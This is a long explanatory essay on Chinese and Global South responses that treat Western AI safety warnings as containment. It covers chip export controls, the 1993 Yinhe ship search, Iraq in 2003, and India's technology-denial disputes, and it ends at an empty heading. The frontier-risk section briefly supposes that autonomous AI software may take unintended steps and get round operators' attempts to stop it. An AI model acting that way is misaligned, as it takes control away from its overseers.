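# Chinese and Developing-Country Responses to Western AI Safety Warnings as a Means of Containment

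## What the containment charge says and who makes it

Containment is a policy of holding back a rival's power, which in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) means denying the rival technology. The containment charge is the claim that a stated safety or security concern about AI is a cover for holding other countries back. Chinese officials make this charge against the United States, most often in response to American limits on the sale of advanced computer chips, and Chinese newspapers and scholars repeat it. Some governments and writers in the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) make their own versions of the charge, which often draw on older disputes over nuclear and chemical weapons.

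The Chinese government's standard charge is that Washington has "overstretched" national security. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated it in November 2026 and accused the United States of abusing export controls to target China's high-tech industry, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reported a broader charge he made in January 2025, that the United States was introducing hierarchies into AI and depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress. Guo did not deny in either statement that AI can be dangerous.

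### Frontier risk, export controls and the nonproliferation regime

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the danger that such models enable mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or escape human control. A model that guides a novice through laboratory work, or finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, could give a small group abilities that once required a state. Software that carries out long tasks alone may also take steps its operators never intended and get round their attempts to stop it. Specialists disagree about how likely and how near these dangers are, but people outside the West worry about them too. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month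 pause on models larger than GPT-4.

An export control is a law that forbids or licenses the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Chips are well suited to such controls because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, and only a handful of companies can design or make the best ones. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are harder to control because anyone who has the file can copy it. The American chip controls date from October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence for chips destined for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to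 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. A January 2025 rule included a control on weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The nonproliferation regime consists of the treaties, inspections and export rules meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its central treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and receives in return a right to peaceful uses (civilian nuclear technology). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material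 of these members, while the five weapon states choose what to open to inspection. Outside the treaty, supplier groups of exporting states agree which sensitive goods to withhold and from whom. The best known, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, was formed after India's nuclear test of 1974. Many of the withheld goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, so export refusals meant to prevent a state from building a bomb can also prevent it from building a power station.

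Governments that complain about AI controls therefore already have terms for their complaint. China's 2019 defence white paper referred to "double standards" in the regime. The Federation of American Scientists, in *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019), read this as a jab at the Trump administration. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a later white paper from China's State Council Information Office, covers nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of science and technology in a single chapter. Complaining about unequal rules is a little awkward for Beijing, because the treaty contains the best-known one and China is among the five states it favours.

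### Three claims inside one charge

Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), a commentary published on 27 March 2025, is a good example of the charge. It came out two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. That week the United States had added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list, saying they sought supercomputing, AI and quantum know-how for military purposes. American intelligence agencies had also just reported that China aimed to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The commentator replied that Washington labels China a threat whenever China is about to lead in a field, and cited electric vehicles and batteries as the earlier case. Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the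 United States was in a panic and predicted that blockades would push Chinese firms to develop their own technology faster.

People who argue in this way usually run together three claims:

1. The danger is invented or exaggerated.
2. The danger is real, but the remedy falls only on rivals.
3. The speaker gains, commercially or strategically, from being believed.

Each can be true without the others. Suppose a firm that sells chimney filters warns that factory smoke is poisoning a valley, and the town council responds by closing the neighbouring town's factories. If a chemist finds the air clean, the danger was invented, and that would be true even if the council had closed every factory and the firm had sold nothing. The smoke may instead be as poisonous as the firm said, and the order still one-sided because the council's own chimneys keep smoking. Or the firm may grow rich on filters even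 though the valley needs them and the council binds everyone equally.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that this post gives him some incentive to stress security. In 2022 he warned that fraud using deepfakes (fabricated video and audio) was already a significant risk. Whether he was right depends on how much of this fraud there was, not on what his employer sells.

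The claim of exaggeration has precedents. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications and found critics recalling the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, supposed Soviet advantages that shaped American policy but turned out not to exist. He and Heeks add that some of these critics think today's alarm rests partly on sincere belief. In the United States, the Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* also faults many assessments of China's forces for distorted evidence and hyperbole. But refuting claims about the danger from China would not refute warnings about frontier risk, which concern the danger from AI models, whoever builds them. The Global Times commentator disputes that China is a threat but does not address whether AI is one.

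The evidence for the claim that the remedies are one-sided is mostly in the text of the rules, which set out who needs a licence and who does not. Guo's January 2025 remark about hierarchies is an example of this version of the charge, which is the hardest to dismiss because it would still hold if every warning about AI proved correct.

The claim about gain is easy to support but proves the least. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, traces how American companies used fear of China to win contracts and fend off regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a vast project to build human-level AI, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But the companies' commercial interests conflict. Anthropic, which builds models, has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells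 the chips, has described the controls as misguided. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead, using the China threat to argue against acting on frontier risk. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder paid for research groups that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's chip policy.

American officials openly acknowledge that they seek strategic gain. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, spoke of keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security when it announced the November rule. The same announcement ends with the bureau's standing mission statement, which includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Holding China back in AI is thus partly declared policy. It remains disputed whether the security reason is sincere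 and whether it would justify the controls on its own.

### How to weigh Chinese sources

The phrase "China says" can introduce the words of a head of state or a columnist. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, ranks official comments by the issuing body's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned her scheme into a guide for readers.

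Foreign ministry spokespeople such as Guo are authoritative, but a press conference remark is the ministry's lowest-ranking form of public statement. A formal ministry statement ranks higher, and a statement in the name of the government ranks higher still. A spokesperson's remark shows the position Beijing wants on record, but not what officials fear in private or what they will do. The same phrases recur for years, so a repeated phrase is evidence of continuity and seldom of a new decision.

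The commerce ministry writes rules as well as issuing statements. On 17 November 2026 it threatened countermeasures if Washington kept its new chip limits, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. That threat may come to nothing. A month earlier, however, the ministry had published draft export controls on China's own most advanced AI, described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and a temporary registration requirement that took effect the same day. Readers can compare the ministry's statements with the text of its rules, though legal texts, whether Chinese or American, cannot prove motive.

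Leaders' speeches carry the most authority but give the least detail. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Xi Jinping's remarks at Politburo study sessions signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The remarks indicate the direction of policy but not what a ministry will eventually require of a company.

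An editorial in the People's Daily represents the Communist Party's Central Committee. Commentaries there under the pen name Zhong Sheng rank lower, though the Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* finds them useful for seeing how Beijing courts developing countries in trade disputes. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily but supports itself with its own revenue, and Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* partly disagrees, saying that the propaganda system has used Global Times to send deliberately vague signals. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) examined threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, the editor of Global Times, and checked whether other official outlets had amplified them. None had, and the researchers judged the threats very unlikely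 to be a government warning. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss says in the China Project guide that Global Times does show the domestic pressure that the government allows to exist and the bounds of acceptable debate.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and for continued chip restrictions on China. China's foreign ministry and the Global Times both criticized him, but only the ministry was speaking for the government. The ministry deplored "fearmongering", while a Global Times editorial called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

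China Daily is an English-language state newspaper aimed at foreigners. Ding's *Telling Real News from Propaganda* reports that the US State Department designated it an operative of the Chinese state in February 2020, and Bachman's *Black and White and Red All Over* (2020) describes a party campaign of some fifteen years to make such foreign-directed media more effective. China Daily's articles are therefore good evidence of the argument Beijing wants outsiders to hear, but not of any debate behind it. Reprints abroad call for the same caution. Pakistan Today's *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions* (2025) carried Guo's January remarks in almost the same words as Shine, a Shanghai outlet, so it is not evidence of opinion in Pakistan.

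University scholars' statements are the most informative and the least binding. Scholars rarely contradict settled party policy in public, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind, and what they choose to write, especially in Chinese for a Chinese audience, gives some indication of what they think. Writers' affiliations also matter. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Research Source Sheet* (2017) places the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations under the Ministry of State Security and the China Institute of International Studies under the foreign ministry. Some writers hold two posts. Ding Gang, for example, is both a senior editor at the People's Daily and a senior fellow at an institute of Renmin University. His Global Times article *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025) compares the AI controls to CoCom,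 the Western technology embargo of the Cold War.

### Four questions for every case

The cases range from a cargo ship to cloud computing, and the same four questions apply to all of them. In each case, "the accuser" is whoever warned of a danger, and "the accused" is the country whose technology or conduct the warning concerned.

Much of the argument over frontier AI risk is about models that do not yet exist, so nobody can inspect them to check the warnings. Testers can examine an existing model if its developer gives them access. In 1993, by contrast, when American officials believed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical-weapon ingredients, inspectors were able to open its containers and found none.

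The remedy may lead to lost sales, delays, or civilian projects that never start, and it may affect countries that nobody accused of anything. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might have to wait for a chip licence because of a dispute between two other states.

*Did the accuser accept the same limits?* The nuclear treaty, by design, does not hold its weapon states to the same limits as other members, at least until they disarm. With AI, the test is whether a government that restricts a rival's computing power also restrains its own companies. Although none of these questions reveals a motive, this one and the one about cost help show whether a remedy is one-sided, and the one about checking helps show whether a danger is invented.

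A government that believes itself the target of containment may retaliate, build its own supply, refuse to negotiate, or complain loudly and accept limits anyway. Its conduct is better evidence than its rhetoric of whether suspicion makes it less willing to accept limits. But conduct needs careful interpretation, as China's draft export controls of October 2026 show. The commerce ministry justified them by citing the risk of misuse and the need to keep AI under human control, which are close to the reasons Western developers give for caution. Yet the draft governs what may leave China and does not limit what Chinese companies may build at home.

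## False weapons accusations: the Yinhe in 1993 and Iraq in 2003

The Chinese container ship Yinhe left China in mid-July 1993 on a scheduled run to the Persian Gulf. American officials believed it was carrying thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, a precursor of nerve gas, to Iran. Both chemicals also have civilian uses. Iraq had attacked Iranians with chemical weapons during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and the Americans suspected Iran of building a chemical arsenal of its own.

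The fullest inside account comes from John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. *Spy vs. Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) includes excerpts from Tkacik's 2001 oral history. Tkacik recalled that in late July the agencies received what they considered "solid gold" intelligence. It reached the president in his daily briefing, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted that the cargo not reach Iran. Some officials wondered whether Beijing was setting them up. The CIA trusted the report but feared that the Chinese would remove the evidence if anyone warned them.

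The diplomats therefore began with a general question, asking the Chinese foreign ministry whether Chinese law forbade the sale of such a chemical to Iran. An official replied the next day that it did. The ambassador, Stapleton Roy, was to make the accusation only once the ship had left Chinese ports. By waiting, the Americans kept their source's information from the Chinese, but they also gave up the simplest way to settle the matter, opening the container in a Chinese port.

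In Singapore, customs officers found that the ship's manifest listed a container bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The containers in the hold stood so close together that nobody could open the doors, so its contents could only be inferred. American military attachés then watched the ship for the twelve hours it spent in Jakarta. Tkacik was speaking from memory, and his dates are imprecise. He put the Jakarta stop in late August, when the ship had already been waiting near the Gulf for weeks.

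### Twenty-four days at sea

American officials first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the Yinhe round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Beijing investigated, reported that the chemicals were not on board, and refused. On 8 August it made the dispute public, accusing the United States of "bullying" and saying that the goods for Iran were paper products, metals and machine parts.

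American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, though a senior official conceded that boarding it on the high seas would be illegal. The ship stayed in international waters for 24 days and ran short of water and fuel. In February 1994, the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says* reported that Di Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, said Washington had forced several Middle Eastern governments to refuse the ship a berth. The Los Angeles Times instead described American diplomats spending days persuading Gulf states to let it dock for a search. Both accounts can be true if the Americans objected only to the ship docking without a search.

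Saudi involvement resolved the standoff over inspecting the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described a plan for the ship to dock at Dammam, where Saudi officials would direct the search. China had argued that a sovereign ship was not open to inspection and that China's word should be enough. With Saudi officials in charge, China could avoid the spectacle of an American search, and American experts could still see the cargo.

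The Yinhe reached Dammam on 27 August. Tkacik recalled that the American side included about 23 CIA people and that a large Chinese delegation had flown in. The inspectors went straight to the suspect container, found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods, and then unloaded the rest. Before the search officially ended, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wu Jianmin announced that an inspection of the Iran-bound cargo had proved China right, although the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that it was unclear whether the inspectors had yet looked into all 600 containers. On 4 September, Chinese, Saudi and American representatives signed a certificate stating that the ship carried no chemical-weapon ingredients, and the State Department confirmed that the search of the 600 containers had found no evidence of the two chemicals.

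### "Unfortunate"

Mike McCurry, the State Department's spokesman, called the inconvenience to the ship and to the two governments "unfortunate". He thanked China for its cooperation but did not apologise. He said the original information had come from "a number of credible sources" and that the dangers of proliferation required the United States to act on such information. An unnamed senior official told the Los Angeles Times that he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what counted was that people noticed the United States was going to act.

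That remark hurt the American case. If the purpose was to send a signal, the truth of the accusation became secondary, which is roughly what Beijing was alleging. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, gave a more careful defence. He argued that an aggressive policy against proliferation has to act on credible information and will sometimes be wrong. He also worried that the embarrassment would make everyone too cautious the next time.

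China answered with a formal foreign ministry statement and a front-page editorial in the People's Daily, both reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The ministry called the United States a "self-styled world cop" and demanded a public apology and compensation, which the Times put at $13 million. The editorial accused Washington of pressuring sovereign states "on the grounds of unfounded intelligence reports". Washington did not apologise or respond to the demand for money.

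Beijing had other grievances that month. Washington had just imposed sanctions over missile parts that it said China had sold to Pakistan, and members of Congress were opposing Beijing's bid for the 2000 Olympics, which was due for a vote on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials and journalists used the same language for the intelligence claims about the Yinhe and the missile parts, to suggest that if the first was wrong, the second might also be wrong.

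Iran also protested. Its ambassador, Kamal Kharrazi, accused the United States of inventing crises to justify its military presence in the Gulf, in a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 6 octobre 1993, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1993). He wrote that American accusations of this kind could only harm the chances of all states accepting the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had opened for signature that January. Other Asian countries joined in the criticism after newspapers reported the result of the search, according to the Stanford University News Service.

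### Why the intelligence was wrong

American officials gave different explanations at different times. In September 1993 some insisted privately that the chemicals had been aboard when the ship left China and that somebody had unloaded them or thrown them overboard. "We know it was on the front end", one told the Los Angeles Times, adding that nobody could track a ship minute by minute.

By April 1997 the claim had weakened. Robert Einhorn, a State Department nonproliferation official, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the government had information that certain goods "were intended to be loaded" on the Yinhe, and had assumed they were. The goods had not been loaded, and he would explain why only in closed session. Einhorn still thought the intelligence agencies had done a good job and that the Chinese had "lucked out".

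Di rejected the idea of a sting, and his account is closer to Einhorn's than to that of the anonymous officials. Sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had refused to let them out. He said the government had not sponsored the sale and did not know of it until it intercepted an American agent's report to Washington. According to Di, Chinese officials then removed the chemicals and assumed the agent would send a correction.

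His sources are anonymous and his account favors Beijing, although it also includes the awkward admission that someone in China had tried to ship the chemicals to Iran. It may also explain why Beijing so firmly denied that the ship carried the chemicals without mentioning the cancelled sale, since telling Washington how it knew would have revealed the interception.

Tkacik thought the incident might have been a deliberate set-up, though he had no proof, or simply bad luck, with a container failing to arrive at the right place at the right time. Based on the evidence from Einhorn and Di, American intelligence had most likely learned of a real planned sale but was mistaken about what the ship carried. The accusation against the ship was false, but Iran probably was buying weapons ingredients from Chinese sellers.

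Di also faulted Washington for humiliating China in public when it could have warned Beijing privately. The record only partly supports him, because Washington did raise the accusation privately first and China made it public. But Washington waited to raise it until the Chinese could no longer check the cargo at the dock.

### What China did afterwards

Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had pointed to the Yinhe since 1993 as a reason not to listen to American intelligence claims. In April 2001, weeks after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, Joseph Fewsmith of Boston University told a US House hearing that the ship had been "repeatedly cited as a case of international bullying".

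Chinese media also say that the United States cut off the GPS signal in the area to stop the ship from navigating, and that this "unforgettable humiliation" led China to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. Chinese engineers had been proposing a national system since the 1980s, so the Yinhe incident cannot have been the only reason. Still, the story adds to the false accusation the lesson that a country dependent on American technology can lose it in a dispute, which is why it matters to the containment charge.

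China's diplomatic response was milder. Jiang Zemin, China's leader, proposed to Washington that the two countries seek more confidence, less trouble, more cooperation and no confrontation, and some hardliners and officers thought him weak for it. In April 1997 China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare relevant chemical plants and admit foreign inspectors. Iran ratified it that November. Kharrazi's prediction was therefore wrong about the two governments with the most reason to feel wronged. Both had other motives for joining, so the affair may still have done harm, but resentment over it did not stop them from joining.

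The terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention may have helped. James Lilley, a former American ambassador to China, told the 1997 U.S. Senate hearing that the Chinese objected to American sanctions laws because the United States had passed them without consulting China. They said the United States could not draft laws to change China's behaviour unless the standards were international. The Convention met that objection. It required the United States to destroy its own chemical weapons, so on paper the accuser accepted the same limits as China, whereas the sanctions laws let Washington judge and punish others.

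Di made a related complaint that Washington was one-sided about missiles. It objected to Chinese missile sales while supplying Britain with Trident submarine missiles, and defended the difference by calling Britain an ally and a responsible state. Di pointed out that China and North Korea were allies too, and that the agreement on missile exports contained no exception for responsible buyers.

### Iraq and the vial

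Far more was at stake in the accusation against Iraq. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for germ weapons, at least 100 tons of chemical agent, and aluminium tubes meant for enriching uranium. He held up a vial to show how small an amount of dried anthrax could cause great harm. The vial was a prop, and Powell did not claim its contents came from Iraq. He said solid sources backed every statement he made.

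United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Council on 14 February that they had found no such weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, though Iraq had yet to account for much of what it once possessed. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began within two weeks.

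The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended. The story of the mobile laboratories had come largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. Powell called the speech a blot on his record. China never received as frank an admission over the Yinhe.

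China had been cautious in the Council. Tang Jiaxuan, its foreign minister, welcomed the American decision to share information and asked members to let the inspectors continue, but he did not call the evidence false. Syria opposed the war openly. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan came under heavy pressure to support a further resolution that would clear the way for force, but the sponsors could not secure enough votes and withdrew their draft on 17 March. Most of these governments wanted time for inspections, a position that did not require them to believe Saddam Hussein.

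Chinese officials have since become much less polite about Powell's evidence. Foreign ministry spokespeople call his vial "washing powder", and in 2021 they used the image to dismiss American accusations over Xinjiang and American intelligence work on the origin of Covid-19. Those disputes are not about AI. Guo Jiakun's complaint about AI in January 2025 was that Washington was ranking countries, and in September 2026 the ministry deplored fearmongering in its answer to Dario Amodei. Neither complaint depends on a faulty intelligence report. Applying the Yinhe and Iraq cases to AI therefore requires an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the accusations are.

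### What two false alarms can prove

The Yinhe and Iraq cases alone do not show how often American weapons accusations are wrong. That would require counting all of them, including those that people forget because they turned out to be true. Later evidence supported several such accusations. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the Syrian building Israel had bombed was very likely a reactor, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to having passed nuclear technology abroad.

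The record on China itself is also mixed. After American officials objected to a Chinese sale of ring magnets (parts for uranium-enrichment machines) to Pakistan, China said its senior leaders had not known about it. Einhorn found this credible because the order was probably worth less than $70,000 and Chinese export controls were rudimentary. China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection and told the Americans that it had removed and penalised the official responsible, rather than treating the accusation as a fabrication. Einhorn said in 1997 that he had seen no breach of the pledge.

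Suspicion about chemicals for Iran also continued after Dammam. In May 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese citizens, two Chinese companies and a Hong Kong company for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997). The United States made this finding under its own law, without a joint search. Readers who distrust American intelligence will give it less weight than the ring magnet case, in which China itself took action.

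Accusations can also become exaggerated when people repeat them, and a claim about dual-use goods can easily become a claim about weapons. At the 1997 U.S. Senate hearing, Ted Stevens, a Republican senator, cited another witness's statement that Chinese sales of poison gas were continuing unabated. Einhorn corrected him, saying that the government had no evidence of poison gas sales, only of sales of ingredients and equipment with legitimate civilian uses. Einhorn belonged to the administration making the accusations, so his correction is some evidence against the view that American officials will say anything that damages China.

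As Gates argued, a government that acts only when it is certain will let real shipments through, so it has to accept some false alarms. How much risk of error is tolerable depends on what the government does next. The Yinhe's owners lost weeks of trade and China suffered a public insult, but the same tolerance for error helped to produce a war in Iraq. A government facing such a warning would be sensible to ask for more evidence as the proposed remedy becomes harsher, rather than assume that the warning is a lie.

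Inspection could supply that evidence because the weapons claims were specific. At Dammam the searchers were looking for two specified chemicals in a finite number of containers, and all three governments signed the findings. But the search could show only that the chemicals were not on the ship when it arrived, so American officials could go on believing that they had once been there. In Iraq the inspectors had to search a whole country with an uncooperative government, and Washington did not wait for them to finish.

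Warnings about frontier risk are largely predictions, and the CIA's errors over the Yinhe and Iraq provide very little evidence about whether those predictions are right. The errors are much more relevant to American claims about particular buyers, such as the March 2025 allegation that certain Chinese companies wanted AI and supercomputing know-how for military purposes. In such cases, an official asserts a hidden fact about the buyer, often from sources the government will not disclose, and the buyer loses access to technology as a result. A joint inspection might test such a claim, if Beijing admitted the inspectors and Washington told them what to look for.

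## Technology denied: India's disputes and China's "peaceful uses" resolutions

Beijing complained that American officials had their facts wrong about the Yinhe, but India objected to the nonproliferation regime because it gave states unequal rights, a complaint that better intelligence cannot settle. India did build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles with the help of foreign technology, but Indian governments objected that five states kept nuclear weapons while telling everyone else to do without. They also objected to "technology denial", in which exporters cited the danger of proliferation when they refused India computers, reactor fuel and rocket engines for civilian work. China has since taken a version of India's complaint to the United Nations on behalf of developing countries.

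### The 1974 test and the suppliers

In the 1950s Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on inspections. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS in the Rajasthan desert.

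India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The idea seemed less strange then than it does now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear blasts for digging and mining, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits. But a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would reconsider nuclear cooperation after any such explosion, and it cut off cooperation after the test. Raja Ramanna, who led the Indian scientists, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

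The suppliers' case starts from this episode. They had sold civilian technology on a promise of peaceful use, and the buyer had used it for a nuclear explosive. In 1975 seven exporting states began meeting in London, as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common rules so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while belonging to the treaty, partly with dual-use machinery bought abroad. In response, the group added a list of dual-use goods to its rules in 1992. Its members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, a condition that did not apply to the five weapon states. India, which had never joined the treaty and wanted to keep its weapons option, would not accept that condition.

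The power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, shows what Indians found unfair. American companies had built it, the United States had promised in 1963 to supply its fuel, and international inspectors already visited it. But a 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to countries that kept any facility closed to inspection, and India lost the American fuel for Tarapur because it did not open other plants to inspectors. After a long dispute, France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s.

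Americans could rightly argue that imported fuel for Tarapur spared India's own uranium for other uses, but India was also right that the United States had changed the terms of a contract after signing it. The dispute left Indian officials with a lasting distrust of American supply promises.

### A supercomputer and a rocket engine

In the 1980s Rajiv Gandhi's government asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the most powerful American computers of the time. India wanted it for civilian work, including forecasting the monsoon, on which Indian harvests depend. Such a computer can also simulate a nuclear explosion or the flight of a missile. Washington refused, but eventually allowed India to buy a less powerful model, the X-MP/14, for weather forecasting under conditions that limited its use.

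In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a substitute. The engineer Vijay Bhatkar and his team completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It was fast because it split each calculation among many small British processors that worked at the same time. Indians remember the machine as proof that denial leads to self-reliance, much as Lü Xiang predicted in 2025 that blockades would push Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. But India could design the computer at home because nobody had cut off its supply of chips, whereas the American controls on AI target chips.

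The dispute over rocket engines delayed India longer. In 1991 India's space agency signed a contract with the Russian company Glavkosmos for cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and for the know-how to make them. India wanted the engines to launch heavy communications satellites. The United States said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group that seven Western-aligned governments had founded in 1987, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on the Indian agency and Glavkosmos. Russia, which wanted space business with the Americans, gave way in 1993. It sold India finished engines but withheld the know-how.

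Indian engineers rightly objected that a missile burning liquid hydrogen could not stand fuelled and ready for launch, because the fuel has to stay at about minus 253 degrees Celsius. The Americans relied on a broader rule that restricts large rocket stages whether they carry satellites or warheads. That rule had some basis in India's own record, since the first stage of its Agni missile, tested in 1989, came from a civilian satellite launcher. The concern about Indian rocketry was therefore reasonable, although a cryogenic engine was an odd technology to restrict because of it.

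India first successfully flew its own cryogenic engine in January 2014. The engineering is very hard, and India might have needed many years even without the sanctions, so they do not explain all of the delay. Exporters who hope to gain time could still consider the case a success, though Indians could object that the sanctions made them depend on foreign launchers for their heaviest satellites for two decades, over an engine that is impractical for missiles.

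### "Nuclear apartheid" and the 2008 exemption

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions in response. That autumn Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh was comparing the division of the world into permanent nuclear haves and have-nots to South Africa's system of white rule, which had ended four years earlier.

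Singh argued that the five recognised weapon states still relied on nuclear weapons for security and had no plan to give them up. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely, which in his view made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. He argued that India had gained nothing from decades of restraint, while facing a nuclear-armed China and a Pakistan that was acquiring the same technology. If deterrence worked for the West, he saw no reason it should not work for India. India's stated preference was still that everyone disarm, and Singh did not claim that nuclear weapons were harmless or that the West had invented the danger.

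The comparison with apartheid is flawed because Black South Africans never consented to apartheid, whereas nearly every state without nuclear weapons chose to join the treaty, and India was free to stay out and did. South Africa dismantled its bombs, joined in 1991 and, under Nelson Mandela's government, helped to secure the 1995 extension that Singh attacked. It evidently thought an unequal treaty was better than none. But consent does not answer Singh's complaint about the weapon states, which had promised to negotiate towards disarmament but kept their arsenals.

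The phrase is also awkward for China, which now speaks for excluded countries, because China's arsenal was one of Singh's reasons for wanting an Indian one.

In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and follow the group's export rules. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

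Critics said that the exemption rewarded India for refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that importing uranium would let it use its own for bombs. Pakistan received no such exemption. American officials could point out that India, unlike A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan, had not sold its nuclear technology abroad. But Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, and the suppliers would probably not have exempted a country of no strategic value. The case supports the claim that exporters apply the rules less strictly to friends. It also shows that a government that had resented the rules for a generation was willing to accept inspections in return for access to nuclear imports.

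India later joined the missile regime and two other supplier groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials. It has not been able to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. China has opposed India's entry since 2016 on the ground that India has not signed the treaty.

### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

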